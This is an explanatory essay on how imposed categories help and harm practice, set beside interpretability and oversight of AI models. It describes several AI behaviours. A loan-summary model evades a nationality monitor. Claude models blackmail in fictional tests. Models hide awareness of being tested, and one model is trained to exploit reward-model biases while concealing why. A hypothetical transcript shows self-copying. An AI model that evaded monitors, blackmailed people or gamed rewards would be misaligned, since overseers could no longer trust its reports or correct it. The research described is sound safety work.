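Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. It earned rewards when applicants of certain nationalities did well, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have attached harsher words to some nationalities. Calling the behaviour "scheming" assumes the model planned it, before anyone has run the experiment to test which explanation is right.

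One documented case can still prove that a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody knows how often it happens or fully understands why, and a developer may need to act on that proof. A borrowed term can also lead to useful experiments. The word "desperate" led researchers to test whether pressure would make Claude cheat, and steering confirmed a prediction they would not have drawn from a neutral name such as "direction 46".

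*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, lists 32 ways in which AI systems can malfunction and names them in the style of psychiatric diagnoses, by analogy and without claiming that machines have mental illnesses. Such a list could help people report incidents in the same terms and notice similar failures in different products. But a shared diagnosis could hide different causes, as it often does in psychiatry. One chatbot may invent facts because it lacks the information, and another because it has learned that confident answers earn approval.

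## How imposed categories helped and harmed practice

Doctors, statisticians and governments have often had to act on categories before anyone knew whether those categories were right. Some imperfect categories proved very useful, while others did great harm even though people agreed on how to apply them.

### Counting deaths in the same way

In August 1900, delegates from 26 countries met in Paris and adopted a common list of 179 groups of causes of death, which later grew into the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Before countries shared a list, their recorded death rates from an illness might have differed only because they used different names for it.

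The list made comparison possible partly by simplifying. Many people die with several diseases, but a basic table counts each death once, so statisticians need a rule for choosing one cause. The *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* treats these joint causes as a separate problem.

Improving the list also has a cost. CDC's *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)* explains that revisions keep the list up to date with medical science but usually cause major breaks in mortality statistics. To measure a break, statisticians classify the same deaths under both versions and calculate

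$$\text{comparability ratio} = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to a cause under the new version}}{\text{deaths assigned to it under the old version}}$$

When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, coders classified the same deaths under both versions. They attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia under the tenth, because its rules more often assigned a death to the disease that had led to the pneumonia. A year with 80,000 such deaths under the old rules would have about 56,000 under the new ones, although nobody's health had changed. An overseer who redefines "deceptive reply" could likewise label one set of transcripts under both definitions before comparing new rates with old ones.

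### Why doctors keep *Shigella* separate

According to *A Tale about Shigella*, the dysentery bacteria *Shigella* infect 80–190 million people a year and kill about 200,000. Bacteriologists have known since 1898 that *Shigella* is closely related to *E. coli*, which lives harmlessly in most people's intestines. In the 1940s they still gave *Shigella* its own genus, with four species.

Genomic evidence doesn't support that decision. *EnteroBase*, a study of a very large collection of bacterial genomes, places all four *Shigella* species inside *E. coli*. *A phylogenomic analysis of Escherichia coli / Shigella group* shows them scattered across three parts of the family tree rather than on a single branch, which suggests that *Shigella* arose more than once.

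The medical reason for a separate name is that a much smaller dose of *Shigella* than of enteroinvasive *E. coli*, which causes a similar illness, makes people ill. *Phylogenetic Analyses of Shigella and Enteroinvasive Escherichia coli* cites experiments in which healthy volunteers fell ill after swallowing between 10 and a few hundred *Shigella* cells. Three strains of enteroinvasive *E. coli* required around 100 million. *Shigella* can therefore spread easily from person to person by hand, and a laboratory report that said only "*E. coli*" might not prompt a health department to look for other cases.

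This boundary also makes it harder to measure how much of the disease enteroinvasive *E. coli* causes, because most government health agencies did not require laboratories to report these bacteria. *Genome-based re-evaluation of the ECA75F sequence* adds that routine tests often fail to distinguish them from *Shigella*, although the two call for different public health measures. The case fits Dupré's view that different classifications can suit different purposes, since biologists studying descent can put *Shigella* inside *E. coli* while doctors controlling an outbreak keep it separate.

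### Lymphoma: translation before agreement

Lymphomas are cancers of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. For most of the twentieth century, pathologists classified them by how the cells looked under a microscope. A widely used American scheme, published by Henry Rappaport in 1956, separated tumours that grew in nodules from those that spread evenly through the tissue. It classed many large-celled tumours as "histiocytic", after a different kind of immune cell, although most later turned out to be made of lymphocytes.

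By the 1970s there were six major schemes for classifying lymphomas. Collins (1975), in *Neoplasms of the immune system*, objected that the existing ones predated modern knowledge of the immune system. He and Robert Lukes proposed classifying each tumour by the kind of lymphocyte it came from, though nobody had yet tested whether this would help patients. European pathologists used different terms, such as "centrocyte" for what Lukes and Collins called a "cleaved cell". Wright (1979), in *The Histopathology of Lymphomas and Pseudolymphomas*, considered most of these terms easy to translate, but complained that a new textbook had confused the schemes badly enough to obscure how lymphomas develop. Doctors reading about a drug trial could not always tell whether its patients had the same disease as their own patients.

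The US National Cancer Institute organised a comparison of the six schemes on 1,175 cases from four institutions. While waiting for the results, Blackledge (1982), in *Hodgkin's Disease and the Lymphomas Vol. 4*, still described "considerable turmoil" in the field. No scheme proved clearly superior, and the institute's group then published the Working Formulation as a way to translate between the schemes, not as a seventh rival. It had ten main types in three grades and required only a microscope. Five-year survival was 50–70% for the low-grade types and 23–32% for the high-grade ones, so the grades helped doctors decide how aggressively to treat a patient and made it easier to compare trial results.

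The grades were too coarse to guide more specific treatment. In *Pesticide Product Use and Risk of Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma in Women*, pathologists assigned 189 of 268 graded tumours, or 71%, to the intermediate grade. *Pathobiology of Hodgkin Lymphoma* describes the same problem in an earlier scheme for Hodgkin lymphoma, from 1944, which was of little clinical use because most patients fell into one subtype but responded very differently to treatment. A scheme adopted in 1965 lasted about 35 years because pathologists could apply it consistently and its subtypes matched outcomes well.

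In 1994 an international group published the Revised European–American Lymphoma classification (REAL), and the World Health Organization (WHO) built its 2001 classification on it. *Artificial intelligence and classification of mature lymphoid neoplasms* describes how this approach came to combine the appearance of cells with their surface proteins, genetic changes and clinical behaviour. The aim was to list distinct diseases, using whichever kind of evidence best distinguished each one.

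One of these diseases was a slow-growing stomach lymphoma associated with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1993 Wotherspoon and colleagues gave antibiotics to six patients, and later biopsies showed no lymphoma in five of them. The Working Formulation had no separate category for this disease, so patients who might need only antibiotics shared a grade with patients whom antibiotics would not help.

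REAL also merged most large-celled tumours of B lymphocytes into one category, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, partly because pathologists could not reliably tell the older subtypes apart. Alizadeh and colleagues (2000) then measured the activity of thousands of genes in these tumours and found two groups that microscopy had missed. One resembled B cells maturing in the lymph nodes, and the other resembled B cells activated to fight an infection. Among 40 patients, 76% of those with the maturing type were alive after five years, compared with 16% of those with the activated type. In a later study of 240 patients, the figures were 60% and 35%.

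Using the split to improve treatment was harder. Wilson and colleagues (2015) tried ibrutinib, a drug that blocks a signal that many activated-type tumours depend on, in patients whose lymphoma had returned or resisted treatment. It shrank the tumours of 14 of 38 patients with the activated type and only 1 of 20 with the maturing type. Another trial, which excluded patients with the maturing type, tested adding ibrutinib to standard treatment in 838 newly diagnosed patients. Outcomes did not improve overall. Younger patients seemed to benefit, while older ones had more side effects and often could not complete their treatment. The subtypes reflect a real difference in biology, but knowing a patient's subtype wasn't enough to choose a better treatment.

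The field split again in 2022, when one group of experts prepared the fifth edition of the WHO classification and another published the International Consensus Classification. *Hodgkin Lymphoma Classification* compares their treatment of Hodgkin lymphoma. WHO kept the name of a rare subtype, nodular lymphocyte-predominant Hodgkin lymphoma, while the consensus group decided it was not Hodgkin lymphoma and renamed it a B-cell lymphoma. The two classifications agree on most diseases, but hospitals and trials again have to state which one they use.

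Old records can remain usable when categories change if they contain more than a label. *Real-world lymphoma cohort in an HIV-endemic setting* combined patients diagnosed under three successive versions of the WHO classification, using their pathology reports, genetic tests and clinical notes to reclassify them under a single version. Overseers of AI models could likewise reclassify old cases if they keep transcripts and activations along with the labels.

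### Homosexuality as a disorder

The DSM listed homosexuality as a disorder from its first edition in 1952 until 1973. The diagnosis encouraged attempts to change people's orientation, some of which used electric shocks, and gave employers and governments a medical excuse for discrimination.

The evidence for calling homosexuality a disorder was weak. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave experts the psychological test results of 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men without saying which were which. The experts could not tell the groups apart and rated them equally well adjusted. Robert Spitzer came to argue that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's functioning, and that homosexuality itself did neither.

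The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders after vigorous lobbying by gay and lesbian advocates, as Bowker and Star (1999) note in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classifications work in institutions. In a 1974 referendum, 58% of the psychiatrists who voted supported the removal. Critics objected that scientists shouldn't settle a diagnosis by a vote. But the original listing had also depended on a value judgement, which many psychiatrists had taken for granted until the campaign made them defend it.

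The mistake in this category was to call these people ill, so better agreement between clinicians would not have fixed it. An overseer could make a similar mistake by naming a probe "defiance" when it accurately detects that a model disagrees with its user. Developers may then train the model to stop disagreeing even when the user is wrong.

### Race classification under apartheid

South Africa's apartheid government needed to assign everyone a race because its laws restricted where people could live, work and go to school by race. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, officials sorted the population into four main groups: whites, Asians, black Africans and "coloured" people, the official term for people of mixed ancestry.

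The government had no scientific definition of these groups. As Bowker and Star describe, the board that heard disputed cases relied on a person's appearance and on whether the community generally accepted them as a member. Officials inspected cheekbones, felt earlobes and pushed pencils into people's hair to see whether the pencils stayed. They classified one twin as coloured and the other as African. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson received his fifth racial classification at 50, after marrying women of different races and moving between neighbourhoods.

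This inconsistency gave officials more power, because they could use either the formal definition or their own impression, whichever suited them. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. In 1984, for example, officials reclassified 795 people, including 518 from coloured to white.

An appeal took 14 months on average. In the meantime, children whose families were trying to have them classified as white could not attend a white school, and attending a coloured school could count as evidence against them. Some took correspondence courses instead.

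Sandra Laing was ten when officials expelled her from her white school in 1966 and classified her as coloured, although her parents were white. She could legally live with them only by registering as their servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years officials classified her as white again, but other white parents still didn't want her in school with their children. As an adult she applied to change her classification so that she could live legally with a black man.

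The main harm from apartheid's racial categories came from what the government used them for. Sorting people more accurately would not have made apartheid just. Racial categories can also help fight discrimination. When the US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on the census, many civil rights groups objected because they feared losing data they needed to show it.

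Bowker and Star conclude that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and not always bad, but say it makes choosing categories an ethical decision. For an overseer, this means asking both whether a label is accurate and what people will do to a model or its users because of it.

### What "other" hides

In one South African hospital, staff could not decide whether an unconscious patient belonged in the white ward or the coloured one, so they put her alone in a side ward. Bowker and Star compare this room to a residual category, a catch-all such as "other" or "none of the above". Putting her there let the staff keep using the existing categories as if nothing were wrong with them.

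*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) shows what imposed categories can hide. Doctors first saw AIDS mainly in gay men, and one early name for it was "gay-related immune deficiency". For several years, people who caught it from blood transfusions and health workers who caught it from patients remained puzzling exceptions, though their cases held important evidence about how the disease spread. It also took officials years to acknowledge publicly that bisexual men were passing it to their wives and girlfriends, many of whom didn't know they were at risk.

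Rules based on frequency can also hide important cases. Australia and New Zealand's list of occupations has 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for jobs that few people hold. Star points out that the prime minister falls into one of them, and that a similar rule for diseases would hide a rare case of bubonic plague.

An overseer could miss a dangerous behaviour in the same way. Suppose 300 of one month's 10,000 transcripts are labelled "other". Of these, 290 contain garbled text and 10 show a model trying to copy itself to another computer. If the next month's figures are 280 and 20, the dangerous behaviour has doubled while the total for "other" is still 300. Reading a random 30 of the first month's "other" transcripts would give the overseer about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10 dangerous cases.

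### People who change because of a label

Categories can also change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. In Lambert's *Hacking and Human Kinds*, the process begins when experts classify a group of people to study, treat or punish them. People in the group react in ways that give it new properties, and the experts then have to revise what they know about it.

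One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Early patients usually had two or three personalities. After the diagnosis became well known in the 1970s, the number of patients rose sharply, and by the late 1980s studies were reporting an average of more than a dozen personalities per patient. In a different kind of loop, gay activists organised around a label and got psychiatrists to remove it.

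Hacking concluded that categories of people differ fundamentally from natural kinds such as copper or tigers. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replies that a category can be a natural kind even if being classified changes how people behave. She also argues that Hacking has not shown that classification causes such changes, because people might have behaved the same way without it.

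In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi accepts that classifying something can change it, but argues that this also happens outside the human world. When doctors identify a bacterium as harmful, they attack it with drugs. Although the bacteria don't understand the label, resistant strains survive, and the doctors then have to add those strains to their classification.

Other philosophers dispute how common looping is and why it matters. Tsou (2025) thinks Hacking exaggerated how often it occurs, but doesn't deny that it does. Laimann, in *Capricious Kinds*, points out that feedback can also make a category more stable. For example, a child whom teachers call bad at mathematics may stop practising and so confirm the label. The deeper difficulty, she suggests, is that human categories often combine an underlying condition with a social status, so researchers can easily mistake the effects of one for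 those of the other.

### Whether models become what people write about them

Language models learn from text that includes research papers and science fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Cooper's objection to Hacking would apply here too, since the models might have misbehaved anyway. But researchers can test this by training nearly identical models with and without the text, which they can't do with a person and a diagnosis.

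*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other's described them choosing acceptable ones. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in 4,174 scenarios. Some scenarios resembled those in the synthetic documents, while others, taken from textbooks, had no matching documents.

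| Training text | Harmful choices, matching scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they did not describe. Those about harmful AI had a small effect in the scenarios they described and none in others. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral text, so this result doesn't show that stories about bad AI caused the problem.

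After both models were trained further as chat assistants, the one that had read the harmful examples chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that models may learn more easily to avoid behaviour already described in their training data. They trained only one model of each kind, and choosing an answer in a quiz is much simpler than acting over many steps.

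OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about harmful AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the versions trained on either kind of document generally behaved as well as or better than the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average results did not differ significantly. The documents may have helped mainly by making the model more familiar with AI safety, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

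Anthropic obtained a larger effect in a more realistic test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. It concludes that a model whose safety training didn't cover such a situation treated it as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to behave. In a related sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that descriptions can improve behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because the new documents also taught the model principles it had not learned before.

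The effect also seems to depend on what the text describes. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of how people use AI affected how far models trusted and cooperated with others. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about harmful AI did not reproduce the antisocial effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead tried to change the meaning of a behaviour, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack.

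These experiments show that descriptions of AI can influence models, but they give little support to the fear that discussing AI misbehaviour makes it much more likely. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped draw attention to the risk, called it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project rejects calls to stop publishing scenarios about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues used one of its scenarios, *AI 2027*, as a source for some of their questions.

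In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that some apparent scheming in tests is an attempt to give safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. Even when told that they were serving real users, models judged between 15% and 55% of conversations to be tests, and did so more often when the prompt was written in the style of an AI researcher. Models that scheme only when they think nobody is testing them should behave well when they suspect a test, but some misbehaved anyway. However, a scheming model might also misbehave if it was unsure whether it was being tested, and Baek and colleagues found that current probing and steering methods could not distinguish scheming from sycophancy towards researchers.

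Training a model against a detector can also change what the detector reads, so a lower reading may not mean the behaviour has become rarer. Publishing a test creates a similar risk, since later models may learn from descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by using models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

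## Whether ordinary language can describe a machine's concepts

The categories in these cases all had names, even the ones that did harm. An overseer may also find an unnamed concept in a model. They could describe it in existing words, however many that takes, or invent a new word for it.

Those who think existing words are enough point out that people rarely need new vocabulary to learn something new, because a sentence can combine familiar words into an unfamiliar idea. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that understanding AI requires new words, accept that any concept may have a description in plain language, but expect many such descriptions to be long and cumbersome. They ask readers to imagine a language without the word "house", whose speakers would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Such a language would also lack "houseboat" and "courthouse".

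Both sides therefore accept that a description may exist, but disagree about whether people could work with it. Suppose a machine's concept takes 40 words to describe. An auditor who refers to it ten times needs 400 words without a name, but only 50 with a one-word name (40 to define it and 10 to use it). Without names, a sentence about how three such concepts interact would need 120 words just to mention them. Saving words is a good reason to coin a term once someone understands the concept, but it doesn't show that understanding the concept requires a new term.

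### What new words are supposed to fix

Hewitt and colleagues base their proposal on three problems. The most basic is that people and machines form different concepts, so people need a way to refer to a machine's concept before they know what it means.

Another difficulty is choosing a level of abstraction. A list of every calculation in a network is exact but far too detailed to understand. A summary such as "AlphaZero will sacrifice material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague to predict many moves. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes. "Thing" applies to almost everything, so it conveys little, while no language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one particular table.

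The last problem is confirmation bias, since researchers like to find human-like concepts in machines. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

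Such a label could have helped in psychiatry, where researchers treated provisional categories as real diseases partly because the names sounded settled. But an overseer can't learn from it when the neuron will respond, and people can come to treat an invented name as a real thing too. Hewitt and colleagues agree that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They add that a new word succeeds only if the concept is just beyond what people already know, so that they can learn it with help.

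Some critics argue that a complete map of a model's circuits would make new concepts unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm in any meaningful sense. They add that more detail isn't always better, since an atom-by-atom description of a computer would explain nothing about its intelligence. These are good arguments for abstraction, but a description in ordinary English is also abstract. Showing that existing words are inadequate would require an example of a machine concept they can't adequately describe.

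### Chess concepts taught without words

The best-studied candidates come from the chess program AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could nonetheless be read from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different chess model encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, reached only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may just discard information that the model no longer needs.

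In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of their AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts missing from human play. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for games between grandmasters. The board positions varied slightly less in AlphaZero's games, so the difference came from how the network processed them.

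To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used the way AlphaZero chooses a move, which is to explore many possible continuations and pick the most promising. They compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a direction $v$ that distinguished them at every step $t$:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

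Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant detail. The preferred continuation must score higher by some margin, because otherwise an all-zero $v$ would satisfy every condition. A direction found this way represents a reason for a plan rather than a property of a single position.

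Most of these directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
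- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the main patterns in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This step removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

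| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but whole-number changes with that mix of gains and losses imply at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report. They call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway. Giving other grandmasters random AlphaZero moves to study would help show whether the gain came from learning the concepts or from looking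 for strange moves.

An example from AlphaZero shows how much of a machine's concept ordinary language can describe. In a chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that same square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed and White better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

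That paragraph describes the plan in familiar words, and provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. It is harder to describe what this plan shares with AlphaZero's solutions to the other puzzles for the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest, roughly, that the plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but warn that this summary may not capture the whole concept. A player who read only the summary probably wouldn't find the moves. The grandmaster who studied the examples, without being given a name or description of the concept, went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

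Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. Their chess experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't compare learning from examples with learning from a careful written description. It does show that people can partly learn a concept before anyone has put it into words. An overseer could try the same with examples from a language model, but in chess a strong program can check each answer, and oversight usually has no such check.

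### Training a new word into a model

A new word can also help people communicate with a model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a word with its own embedding. They put the word into requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. They then train only the new embedding, so that the word makes responses showing the concept more likely. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt.

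An earlier trial by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this method to capture one of the machine's own concepts. They had Google's model Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word captured something about what Gemma rates highly, but people would still have to study the answers to learn what that was.

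The later study asked the model instead. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven concepts in a small version of Gemma and asked it what each word meant. It could often answer, although it had never seen a definition. To check an answer, they put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the word's effect remained:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word or description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

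| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, worked nearly as well as the new words. Single English words did much worse. This supports the view that existing language can adequately describe a machine's concepts if the descriptions are long enough.

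Two rows show why such scores should be interpreted carefully. Anyone could explain the fourth concept by writing "use the word 'like' often", yet the description from Gemma's answers closed only 32% of the gap, so a failed description doesn't show that a concept is inexpressible. A description can also reproduce a behaviour while misdescribing the concept. The one for the wrong-answer word called for random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences, which made the answers even worse than the training examples, but it left out that the word simply meant "incorrect".

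English words can also mean something different to a model than they do to people. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to mean "one sentence long", it produced "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who read "lack" in a model's description of its own behavior would probably not realize that it referred to short answers.

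The seven concepts can't show whether some machine concepts need new words, because each began as an English instruction to the model that wrote the examples. A further experiment came closer by training a word to mean "an answer that a stronger model would find more probable". This concept has a technical definition, but there is no obvious way to describe what such answers look like. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word conveyed the concept to the model, but it gave people no description of what makes an answer more probable.

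### Turning activations into English

Natural language autoencoders take the opposite approach and use existing words for whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that describes activations the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds them from the descriptions the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. Training makes the difference between the original and rebuilt activations small:

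$$\text{loss} = E\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's description, $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output, and $E$ is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because a choice of words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions.

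Researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}}{E\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the descriptions explain 70% of the variance.

This loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They show it pieces of text and ask it to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" where each piece ends. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the summaries back into activations. After this stage, the reconstructions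 explain about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style, then raises the figure to 60–80% in three Claude models.

The two copies could still have developed a private code, perhaps using machine-only synonyms such as "lack". To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' ordinary meaning.

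### What the descriptions revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts entirely in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that its training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and later found such data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what prepared question would have led them to this explanation. A prepared list of concepts would not have helped either, because nobody would think to include "thinks the user is secretly Russian". Ordinary language could still express this unexpected idea by combining familiar words.

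The researchers also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, but didn't say so. They took descriptions from 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives a rate of 26% for a well-known set of coding problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

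These percentages depend on the counting rule. Each response has 50 descriptions, and a single mention of testing is enough to flag it, so if one description in a thousand mentioned testing by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged. The method can also miss real cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned one. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. Flags became more common when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the rate and usually lowered it.

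The third use was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Auditors with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

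The sparse autoencoder in this test had latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that united them. A sentence can express such an idea by combining words, but a sparse autoencoder needs a latent for it. Earlier auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fictional documents, so this one failed partly because of what it was trained on. The verbaliser also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. It may have already known about the biases rather than reading them all from the activation. Such knowledge would still help an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions translate activations.

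### Descriptions that identify without explaining

The descriptions often contain false details. The verbaliser might correctly identify a text's topic as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more often right than specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be right if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

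In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem lies in how researchers score the descriptions. Suppose a description is "This state occurs with words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, the second half could be false or missing without affecting the score. The score depends on whether a description picks out an activation, as "the Lone Star State" picks out Texas, and not on whether it explains what the activation does.

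Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true descriptions aid reconstruction, since deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the difference was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text that the model had read. Overseers most need claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against a transcript.

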